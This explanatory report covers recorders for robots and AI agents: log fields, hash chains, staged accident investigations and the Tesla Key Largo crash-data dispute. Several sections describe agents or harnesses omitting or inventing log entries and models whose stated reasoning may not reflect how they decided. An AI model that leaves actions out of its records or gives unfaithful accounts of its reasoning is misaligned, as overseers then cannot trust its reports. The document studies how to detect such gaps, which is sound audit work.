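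The draft also has a field, `actD`, for the movement the controller ordered, alongside `actV` for the actual position. Suppose a care robot's log contains `actD 003:+0090.00` and `actV 003:+0012.00`. The controller ordered joint 3 to move to 90 degrees, but the joint was at 12. Something may have blocked the arm, the motor may have failed, or the arm may have only just started moving. An investigator who saw only the actual position might conclude that the controller had ordered the joint to stop at 12 degrees.

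In the draft standard, every field in an operational record is optional except sizes, times and checksums, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. Winfield described the draft as incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), because it covers only the data and their format. By then his team had built and tested model recorders for two small robots.

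Charisi and colleagues also wanted the recorder to store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning. For the care robot's exercise rule, it would store whether each of the four conditions held and which duty followed. The record for the patient with the sore knee would read "too few repetitions: no; physical problem: yes; duty: show next exercise", and any reader could see that the rule was at fault. If the recorder stored only a decision code for "show next exercise", the record would look normal. The draft has no dedicated field for such conditions, but a manufacturer could put them in a field it leaves open.

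### How far back the store reaches

The recorder stores up to a fixed number of operational records. Once it is full, each new record overwrites the oldest, so the recorder always holds the most recent stretch of operation.

Images largely determine how long that stretch is. A robot that stores one 50-kilobyte image a second produces

50,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.3 gigabytes a day.

A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about a week of images stored as raw bytes, but less than four days of images in the draft's format, because the draft writes them as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte. The draft's example of an operational record without an image takes about 250 characters. At one record every two seconds, that is about 11 megabytes a day, and the card would hold eight years of records.

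In the draft, images and small records share one store, so this morning's images can overwrite records of last week's decisions. A separate store for images would preserve months of decisions with little extra storage. This matters especially for ethical complaints, because a patient's family may take weeks to decide that a robot treated her disrespectfully. After an accident, someone also has to copy the log or stop the recorder, because new records will eventually overwrite the evidence if the robot is put back into use.

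Recording less often saves space, but the log may miss short events. The draft suggests storing movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, images every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur. In the two seconds between movement readings, a robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre, and an arm could strike somebody and return to its place. The recorder in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) stored 12 values every second for a powered suit worn on the arms, including the signals that activated its elbow motors. On the day of a staged accident, a fault left the wearer's muscle signals out of the log. A recorder should therefore raise an alarm when an expected signal stops arriving.

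### Data flow in one direction

The draft requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder. The recorder must not affect the robot's operation, a condition Winfield had already set for his own code in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). This rule improves safety because a faulty recorder that could influence the robot might cause accidents.

Winfield and colleagues' draft also says the log will help robots explain themselves. A user could ask "Why did you just do that?" and the robot would look up the answer. In a footnote, they admit that the robot's control system would then have to read its own recorder, which violates the rule that nothing returns from the recorder to the controller. They don't resolve the conflict. A separate program could avoid it by reading a copy of the log and answering on the user's phone. If the robot speaks the answer itself, the log does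 affect its behaviour, though perhaps harmlessly.

### A chain of three entries

Each record in the draft ends with a *checksum*, a short number that the recorder computes from the record's contents. A reader repeats the calculation, and a different result means the record has changed. The draft calls for a 64-bit non-cryptographic function but provides only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits. Even 32 bits are enough to detect accidental damage, because random corruption would go unnoticed only about once in four billion cases. The checksum does not protect against someone who edits a record and then computes a new checksum.

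A *cryptographic hash*, such as SHA-256, is also a number computed from data, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same one. Replacing the checksum with such a hash would not be enough, since the forger could recompute that too. The usual remedy is to chain the hashes, so that each one covers both its own entry and the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes this as

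hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is entry number i in a standard format, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a care robot logs three entries:

1. 10:02:00, user says "stop"
2. 10:02:01, robot continues lifting
3. 10:02:04, user cries out

Somebody later changes the second entry to "robot stops lifting". Whether a check reveals this depends on what else the forger changes and on who holds a copy of the last hash:

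| What the forger changes | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Entry 2 | Entry 2 no longer matches h₂ |
| Entry 2 and h₂ | Entry 2 matches, but entry 3 no longer matches h₃ |
| Entry 2, h₂ and h₃ | Everything matches |
| Entry 2, h₂ and h₃, when an outsider already holds the old h₃ | The new h₃ differs from the outsider's copy |

When an operator controls the whole log, a hash chain protects against tampering only if someone else has a recent hash. The outsider needs to store just that 32-byte hash and never has to see the entries.

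Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) built a recorder for AI agents that publishes such hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. It combines the hashes of 100 events by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains (a *Merkle tree*). Publishing one hash for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on an inexpensive blockchain. At one event a second, an intruder who took over the machine could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of the record without contradicting a published hash.

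In tests on a log of 10,000 events, the chain alone detected an edit or a deletion at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later event whose hash would fail to match. Adding the Merkle tree exposed these changes too. Only publication exposed a forked log, in which the operator shows different histories to different people. If the parties can agree on someone they trust to hold the hashes, they don't need a blockchain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that simpler arrangements may then be better.

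None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If the robot had misrecognised the spoken word "up" as "stop", the chain would preserve the error. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a published hash can help prove that a record existed and has not changed, but does not automatically prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the contents are true.

### Entries that nobody wrote

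A chain also cannot prove that it is complete. If the robot had never logged its decision to continue lifting, the other two entries would still form a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof of this limit. A log that contains no breaches could have come from an agent that did only what it logged, or from one that also committed a breach and left it out. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so can never certify that no breach occurred. Signatures and outside copies of hashes do not help, because they cover only the entries that the agent's side submitted.

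Entries can go missing by accident. Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead and records each decision in a hash chain. When the database was set to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, crashes destroyed seven decisions that had already reached the agent's software, yet every chain still passed its check. The service normally stores each record before it answers. With this design, it lost no delivered decisions in 70 runs covering 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of deliberate fault.

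Recording decisions slows the service. Writing the log entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision at low load, and one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second on the test laptop. The log also includes some decisions that never took effect. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the requester got no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the requester's two-second deadline. An auditor who finds "refund allowed" in the log therefore can't assume that anyone paid the refund.

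Shaw's design conflicts with the rule that a recorder must not interfere, because a full disk can stop the agent. Stopping is reasonable for a refund, since the customer can wait, but a robot holding a patient halfway out of bed should not freeze because its log is full. Operators can set Shaw's service either to refuse an action it cannot record or to let the action run and record the gap in a local journal. Most operators would probably need both settings, for different actions.

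The software that writes the log may also omit things or make them up. An agent's *harness* is the program that passes messages between the language model and its tools, and it normally writes the log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the log. They then altered one harness so that it omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

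They also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the request and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the request nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs omitted calls that SWE-agent had rejected, either for this reason or because an argument was invalid. Those logs contained no false entries and no sign that anything was missing. Careful reading is an unreliable way to find such gaps. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms detected about half of the changes, and a panel of human readers detected 37 per cent.

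Keeping a second log outside the harness worked much better. The team placed one logging program between the harness and the model, and another at the points where the agent started processes or changed files. The harness could not alter what either program recorded. If an entry appeared only in the outside log, the harness had omitted it; if it appeared only in the harness's log, the harness had invented or changed it. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, the team found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. The outside log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the team stored it.

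The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so logging weeks of work might cause problems that did not appear here. The outside log recorded a command's output only when the harness passed it to the model. The output of a run's last command never goes back to the model, so the log recorded only whether that command had succeeded. An operator who controlled both logs could falsify both, although the model's provider may hold a third copy. In this test, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly.

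*HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points that an agent's work has to pass through: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if entry 41 is followed by entry 43, an auditor knows that entry 42 is missing. An action that bypasses all five points would still go unrecorded.

### What an agent's recorder has to hold

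A language-model agent has no wheels or infrared sensors, so its recorder needs different fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues store eight for each action. Suppose the bank's assistant can also email documents, and one of them goes to the wrong person:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | Send the loan statement to the customer's address |
| Policy check | Rule on outside emails, version 12: allowed |
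| Human approval | A loan officer approved it at 14:03 |
| Execution | The email program sent the statement to another address |
| Effects | The mail server accepted the message |
| Sources used | Customer file 311, with its hash; live system, not a test |
| Software used | Hashes of the agent program and the email tool |
| Delegation | The loan-processing agent requested the email |

Intent and execution correspond to the robot's ordered and actual movements. Here they show that the model proposed the right address and the fault came later. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a test with planted incidents, a text search of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one.

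These eight fields omit the model's version and its standing instructions, both of which an investigator needs. Zhao asks for identifiers of the model, its tool descriptions and each control, such as an approval step, to check whether the agent in use is the one the operator documented. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a ledger that also covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and deployment, so that an investigator could trace how a version was produced. The recorder must also store the model's output, because running the same version again may not reproduce it.

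The record of an approval should specify what was approved. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm requires a person to approve the recipient and the file whenever an email with an attachment is sent outside the firm. For one email, the firm's authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved the recipient and the file's hash. The mail gateway recorded delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. This shows that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account, but the authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and file. Even the server's record of the first approval cannot show that the user read the document.

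Long tasks create another gap, because the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary when the conversation outgrows the space available. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries preserved on average only 17 per cent of the user's constraints. Suppose a user says "don't email anyone outside the firm", a summary drops that instruction, and the agent emails an outsider three hours later. In a log of tool calls, the model would appear to have ignored the instruction. If the recorder also stored what each summary kept and dropped, an investigator could see that the instruction no longer reached the model.

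Shah and Kathrotia's recorder therefore writes an entry whenever information moves, for example into the model's input, a summary, long-term memory or an action. It also counts how often the agent uses each approval, because an agent that retries a task can use one approval several times. In 240 test runs, half with planted faults, its records exposed 98.3 per cent of the faults. Records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common tracing standard, exposed 23.3 per cent, and a log of tool calls exposed 16.7 per cent. The comparison favours the new design because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault it was built to expose. The results are better evidence of which fields reveal which faults than of how the recorder would perform in ordinary use.

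Such records take little time to write and little space to store. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, with median write times between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of record. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds. A task with 1,000 entries fills about half a megabyte, and a single 50-kilobyte image takes as much space as 95 entries. Archiving 1,000 full screenshots from an agent that works by looking at a screen takes hundreds of megabytes or more. The text records stay small because many of their fields are hashes that point to documents stored elsewhere, and a deleted document can't be recovered from its hash.

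Even a complete transcript can omit something that affected the outcome. A server running a language model often stores intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which an agent abandoned a course of action and the harness removed it from the text, but the server kept the calculations. In 25 of 63 cases, these stored calculations changed a later decision. The recorder should therefore note which stored calculations the server used or, if the provider doesn't disclose this, note that it doesn't.

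Operators still have no settled format for these records. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

### Is the logged reason the real one?

The robot standard leaves space for a reason next to each decision code. In a simple robot, the reason can be reliable. If the program turns the robot left whenever a sensor reading passes a threshold, and the same line of code logs "obstacle detected", the logged condition caused the turn. Even if sunlight rather than an obstacle triggered the sensor, the log still records why the robot turned. The same is true of the care robot, whose rule engine derives each duty from recorded conditions.

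A language model's stated reason for a decision is text that the model generated, and it may not describe how the model reached the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this text out of their recorder. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Leaving it out loses evidence, because even an incomplete account of a decision may reveal that the model misread an instruction.

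One possible check is whether the reasoning fits the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then produce a path for the car. It shows that if the reasoning produces the path, every step must be consistent with the others. But consistency doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the path, because a model could choose the path directly from the camera image and write matching reasoning alongside it.

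In the same work, an annotator compared a driving model's reasoning before and after further training on 200 samples. The model's paths often improved even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the reasoning and the paths are loosely linked, although Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

Changing something and seeing what happens is more informative. Suppose the car changes lanes and the log lists a fallen tree as the reason. An engineer can edit the tree out of the image and run the model again. If the car still changes lanes, the tree was probably not the reason. The engineer can also keep the original image and overwrite the written decision, for example replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", to see whether the path changes to match. This tests whether the model uses its written reasoning, since it might react to the tree without using its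 own account of it. An accident investigator mostly needs to know whether the tree affected what the car did.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) overwrote the reasoning of a language-model agent. In one case it forced the agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, but the final answer was almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The agent was right not to adopt the falsehood, but a log of that reasoning would have misrepresented how it reached its answer. The case may exaggerate the problem, because the model had learned the answer in training. It would not have learned the answer to a particular customer's loan application, so its written reasoning may affect that decision more.

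An independent log can show whether an agent did what it claims. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the tool calls an agent reports with those a separate program intercepts. If an agent says it ruled out a fault in the network's address system, the intercepted calls show whether it ran the check, but not why it then chose one repair over another.

The recorder should therefore label a model's reason as the model's own statement, and store the inputs engineers need to rerun the decision. Suppose the bank's log gives "irregular income" as the reason for a refusal. The bank can rerun the stored application with the same total income spread evenly over the year. If the model now approves the loan, the irregularity made the difference. If it still refuses, the logged reason may be false, or the applicant may also have had too much debt, so that either problem alone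 was enough for a refusal. The bank would then have to change the income pattern and the debt, separately and together. If the model's answers vary between runs, the bank would also have to run each variant of the application many times and compare the refusal rates. All of these tests need the original model version, so the bank should make sure its contract keeps that version available for as long as applicants can complain.

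## Investigating an incident from the record

After an accident, someone has to work out what happened before they can test an explanation by rerunning the system's decision with changed inputs. The cause may lie partly outside the system. RoboTIPS, a British research project that began in 2019, studied how to investigate accidents involving robots. Its researchers built ethical black boxes, staged accidents and asked investigators to find the causes.

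The project's central claim is that a recorder doesn't make anyone safer by itself. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue that safety comes from including the recorder in "a social process of investigation", in which people weigh its data against other evidence and draw lessons. Someone has to read the log, but the process need not be a formal inquiry. In a May 2022 blog post, Winfield included debugging among his reasons for a standard recorder, and an engineer can make a robot safer by using the log to find and repair a fault.

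### From a log to an explanation

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the methods of air and rail investigators, who ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. It illustrates the procedure with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. The robot should have called for help, but a paramedic sees it moving aimlessly around the flat.

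Investigators should first secure the log, because new entries may overwrite old ones and a restart may change the robot's memory. Witnesses can also disturb the evidence unintentionally. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues used online interviews and drawings of the scene to take 22 volunteers through a version of Rose's accident. Seven tried to find out why the robot was offline or to reconnect it, for example by looking for a reset button. Getting help for Rose matters more than preserving evidence, but investigators need to know what people did to the robot. They should then copy its memory, give an outsider a hash of the copy, and work only from the copy.

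Next, the investigators have to align the clocks. The robot and the flat's central hub, which links it to sensors around the home, may keep different times. Suppose a kitchen sensor registers the fall at 14:05 by the hub's clock, and the robot logs a lost connection at 14:03 by its own. Both devices also logged the robot connecting that morning, at 09:00 by the robot's clock and 09:04 by the hub's. The robot's clock is therefore four minutes behind the hub's, so the robot lost the connection at 14:07 by the hub's clock, two minutes after the fall rather than two minutes before it, as the uncorrected times suggest. It had time to receive the sensor's signal and call for help, so the investigators should look for a fault in its fall detection. A second shared event, closer to the accident, would show whether the difference between the clocks was changing.

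In the published case, the recorder showed that the connection had been failing on and off for 24 hours and was down when Rose fell. It also held faulty navigation data and several spoken requests for help with the connection, but no entry for the fall. The investigators learned the rest from people. Rose said that she had climbed on a chair, and witness statements established that she was not wearing her alarm bracelet. From the paramedics' description of her condition, the investigators concluded that she had been too weak to call the robot from more than two metres away. The cleaner said that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, as the housing complex required, which explained the sensor failures shown in the log.

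Witnesses also guess at what happened. Some of the role-play volunteers suggested that the robot had tipped over the stool Rose was standing on, which an investigator could check against the robot's recorded positions. Witnesses may also describe a robot as if it were alive. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report that investigators interviewed for RoboTIPS expected witnesses to call a robot "shy". If a witness says the robot "didn't want" her in the kitchen, the investigator should ask what the robot did. Salvini and colleagues also warn that people may make the opposite mistake and trust a machine's account more than a person's because machines seem unable to lie or forget.

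To test explanations, Winfield and colleagues use *why-because analysis*. The investigators list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not, and draw a graph linking each outcome to its causes. They check each link with a counterfactual question: if A had not happened, would B still have happened? Rose's case has two outcomes to explain. The robot played no part in her fall, but it failed to raise the alarm afterwards, and there were several reasons for that:

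| What could have alerted the robot | Why it failed | Would correcting this alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rose calling out | The robot was too far away to hear | No, the robot could not have passed on the alarm |
| The robot's own sensors | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | No, for the same reason |
| Rose's alarm bracelet | She had forgotten to put it on | No, its signal also had to travel through the hub to the robot |
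| Sensors around the flat | The connection to the hub was down | Probably, because a working connection would also have let the robot call for help |

Rose forgot her bracelet, but wearing it would have made no difference, so a recommendation that the robot remind her to wear it would have been useless by itself. The investigators therefore recommend that the hub be able to make emergency calls directly. Their first priority is a backup connection over the mobile network, and they want the robot to report connection failures to an engineer instead of to Rose.

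### Three staged accidents

Winfield and colleagues wrote both the case and the method, so the investigators had every clue they needed. Staged accidents test the method better. The project staged its first in 2022, based on Rose's story and using Pepper, a humanoid robot. Volunteers played the injured person and the witnesses. Two investigators who had not seen the accident examined the scene, the witnesses' accounts and the recorder's data. According to RoboTIPS (2025), they correctly worked out the robot's role in both the April pilot and the full July exercise.

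The second exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become attached to a robotic dog. The attachment became a source of stress, partly because a software virus changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the harm. The investigators used the recorder and the witnesses to find out why the dog had misbehaved. A recorder inside a toy can hardly measure a child's distress, so an inquiry into psychological harm is likely to depend more on people than an inquiry into a collision does.

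These two results are hard to assess because the project has published little about how the investigators reached them. The project announced a full report on the care-robot exercise, but its list of *publications and useful links* includes no paper devoted to that exercise.

Winfield and colleagues give a much fuller account of the third exercise, the staged accident with a powered suit in February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the suit, gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes unsupervised. A box falls on his face. He says the suit stopped responding, while his manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement.

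The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The recorder showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul's account. But the muscle signals were missing from the log, and a quick shove could have happened between two of the once-a-second readings.

The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they concluded that the suit had lost power. They were right, since the team had disconnected it as part of the plan. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but later in the paper they acknowledge that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. They propose a regular "heartbeat" entry to distinguish the two. The log had no such entry, but the witnesses' accounts fit a loss of power better than a recorder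 fault. Paul said that the suit had kept him from shielding his face, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the suit was stiff.

Without the log, the manager's theory might have prevailed. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure not entirely within their control. Paul did contribute to the accident by working unsupervised, but the investigators learned this from witnesses, not from the recorder. They therefore made recommendations about both people and equipment. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the suit, a manager's instruction to stop should be binding, and the suit should not freeze under load when the power fails.

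Afterwards, the investigators said they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in this, because a log can be persuasive but incomplete. One compromise would be for investigators to hear each witness's full account first, then read the log and interview the witnesses again. The investigators also struggled to interpret the muscle-signal data and asked for software that could plot or replay the log.

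The exercises show that a small team can make good use of a recorder, but not how much the recorder adds, because no second team investigated the same accident without one. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation of the suit, had co-written the project's 2020 framework, though the project team did not brief him on the scenario. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since no witness risked losing a job and the suit's manufacturer helped run the exercise.

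### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The manufacturer's position was very different after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

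According to Electrek (2025), the car bundled its sensor video and other data into one file and sent it to Tesla within about three minutes. When Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy of this "collision snapshot" for deletion. This deletion was automatic and, according to court testimony, standard practice. It left Tesla with the only readily accessible copy of the evidence.

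Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician gave him some data and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that contradicted it. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025), the technician agreed in court that downloading Autopilot data was outside his expertise.

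Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and spent years trying to get the snapshot, which the company said it did not have. In 2024 their lawyers recovered the two computers from the highway patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger software updates and destroy the deleted file. That October he examined a forensic copy of the memory and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot.

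A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the server's copy, but the company later said in court that it had held the data on its servers all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety, while a lawyer for the plaintiffs considered it intentional. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving the data.

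The recovered data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at a steady 60 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that the same video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. The detection distances do not establish who was to blame, because a driver watching the road might have seen the signs and reflectors at its end much earlier.

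In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, calling the data dispute an "irrelevant issue". In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing Electrek. With a compensatory award of about $43 million, that limit would be roughly $129 million.

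### Access without the operator's permission

The Benavides family depended on Tesla, their opponent, to produce the evidence, so it made little practical difference to them whether Tesla hid the file or failed to find it. If the car had also sent a hash of the snapshot to an outsider, nobody could have disputed for years whether the file existed. To preserve the contents as well, an independent body would need to hold a full copy or have the power to collect one immediately after an accident.

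Investigators will usually still need the manufacturer's help to understand the data. Winfield and colleagues' 2020 framework proposes a team with an independent leader, two independent experts (one on robots and one on how people interact with them), a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. Two of these five people work for organisations that may be at fault. Their involvement is acceptable if they answer questions and explain the system, but not if they control the only copy of the log or decide which parts of it the others see.

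Greentheonly had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, and few families could find someone with his knowledge. He says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. With a shared, published format, any competent expert could read the record, and one replay program could serve many kinds of robot, though Winfield and colleagues expect that cars, healthcare robots and toys will need separate standards.

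Investigators also need authority to look beyond the machine. In Rose's case, they interviewed the cleaner and asked the manager of the housing complex about its organisation and equipment. An investigator with access only to the robot's log would have found a broken connection and damaged sensors, but not the cleaning rule that was likely to damage the next robot too. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues could find no British body with the right expertise for accidents involving social robots. They doubted that either the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator could investigate one properly.

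### Learning from accidents and assigning blame

Serious accidents are too rare to reveal every weakness, so safety investigators also study near misses. The English health service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, and only about 50,000 of these involve moderate or severe harm or death. If a care robot loses its connection for an hour and nobody falls, the fault is still the same one that left Rose on the floor. A report could lead to a backup connection before anyone needs it.

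People will be slow to make such reports if they expect to be punished. Rose's cleaner might not have mentioned the disinfectant if she had thought she would lose her job, even though she was following instructions. Airlines and hospitals therefore often separate their safety teams from line management and do not use what staff tell these teams in disciplinary action. After a major air accident, the rules can also bar people from using information from the safety investigation to punish individuals or sue companies.

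But victims may also need compensation and need to know who was responsible. In the Florida case, the crash data came out through the lawsuit. If a safety inquiry had obtained the snapshot but kept it out of court, the family would still have lacked the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to protect what people tell safety investigators, so that the cleaner can speak freely, while giving courts access to the original log so that the manufacturer cannot use the inquiry to keep its data secret.

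A company that expects its logs to appear in court has a reason to record less, and it may design the system with a future lawsuit in mind. Salvini and colleagues cite the example of a carmaker that sets its drowsiness alarm to go off at the first sign of tiredness, which could reduce its liability after a crash. A court might take the alarm as proof that the driver was unfit to drive, when it mainly reflects a cautious setting. Regulators could limit both problems by requiring manufacturers to record certain data and disclose such alarm thresholds.

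Winfield has also lobbied for mandatory incident reporting. He recounts in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025) that an international conference on AI safety included it in its call to action that year. The law could require reporting and still protect individuals. For example, it could require a care company to report that its robots keep losing their connection, and forbid the company to punish the employee who pointed this out.

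## Comparing the records of several systems

Rose's investigators worked mainly from one robot's log. A collision at a junction can leave several logs that each put the pedestrian in a different place, and a global-view auditor has to reconcile them. *Putting Accountability of AI Systems into Practice* (San Miguel, Naseer and Inakoshi, 2020) presented the Global-view Accountability Framework, the Fujitsu design on which this component is based.

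### Five vehicles and a pedestrian

The framework has six components:

- The *information collector* receives data from each AI system and converts them to a common format.
- The *conflict auditor* looks for discrepancies. If it finds one, it calculates a single value, called the "global information", to replace the conflicting ones.
- The *confidence score generator* rates how far to trust each system on each kind of perception.
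- The *activator* sends corrective orders to systems whose perception differs from the global information.
- The *historical data store* keeps everything the framework receives, processes and sends.
- The *report generator* supplies data to outsiders, such as insurers assessing a claim.

In the demonstration, four cars and a van approach a junction where a pedestrian wants to cross. Car 2 cannot see the pedestrian because two other cars are in the way. Shortly before an accident, three vehicles report the pedestrian's position along one axis as 650, 400 and 600. The true position is 600. None of the vehicles has a history yet, so each has the maximum confidence score of 1, and the global information is the plain average:

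(650 + 400 + 600) / 3 = 550.

No vehicle reported 550, and nobody is standing there. The framework nevertheless sends this figure to every vehicle that perceived something different or saw nothing. Taken literally, that includes car 3, which was right:

| Vehicle | Reported position | Error | Error after adopting 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 | 650 | 50 | 50 |
| Car 1 | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| Car 3 | 600 | 0 | 50 |
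| Car 2 | None | Unaware of the pedestrian | 50 |

The correction helps cars 1 and 2, leaves the size of the van's error unchanged, and makes car 3 less accurate. San Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that 550 is wrong and expect better results once the framework has learned which vehicles are reliable.

All of this happened in a simulator, though the researchers planned real-world trials. The paper does not report how often the framework found the right position or whether it prevented any accidents. In the scene the paper describes, the accident still happened.

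### Mean, median and weighted mean

The *median*, the middle value when the reports are in order, would have given the right answer here. The reports are 400, 600 and 650, so the median is 600. If car 1 had reported 0 instead of 400, the median would still be 600, but the mean would have dropped to 417. The median stays roughly right as long as more than half of the reports are roughly right, however wrong the others are.

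The framework instead relies on confidence scores. If c is a vehicle's score and x its report, a confidence-weighted mean is

estimate = Σ(c × x) / Σc.

Suppose the van has a score of 0.8, car 1 has 0.4 and car 3 has 1.0. The estimate is then (520 + 160 + 600) / 2.2, or about 582. This is better than 550, but car 1 still pulls the estimate 18 units away from the truth.

The formula printed in the paper is unclear. Its denominator is the number of systems minus (1 − c × x) for each system with a score below 1. With the scores above, the denominator would be 681 and the pedestrian's position would be about 1.9, which makes no sense. If the x in the denominator is a misprint and the subtracted term is (1 − c), the denominator is 3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 2.2, the sum of the scores, and the formula becomes the weighted mean.

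Some conflicting records cannot sensibly be averaged. If one car recorded a traffic light as red and two recorded it as green, the auditor can only take a vote or look for other evidence. Positions can be averaged, but the auditor first has to establish that the reports concern the same person at the same moment. If there were one pedestrian at 400 and another at 600, a single estimate of 550 would omit one of them and misplace the other. If a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 metres a second, two accurate reports half a second apart will differ by 70 centimetres.

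### How a correct vehicle loses its reputation

After each comparison, the framework updates the confidence scores based on how reliable each system has seemed in the past, what the majority perceived, and how close each report was to the others. In the example, the scores of the van and car 1 fall, while car 3's score stays the same or rises slightly. This is the right result, but only because car 3's report happened to be the closest of the three to 550.

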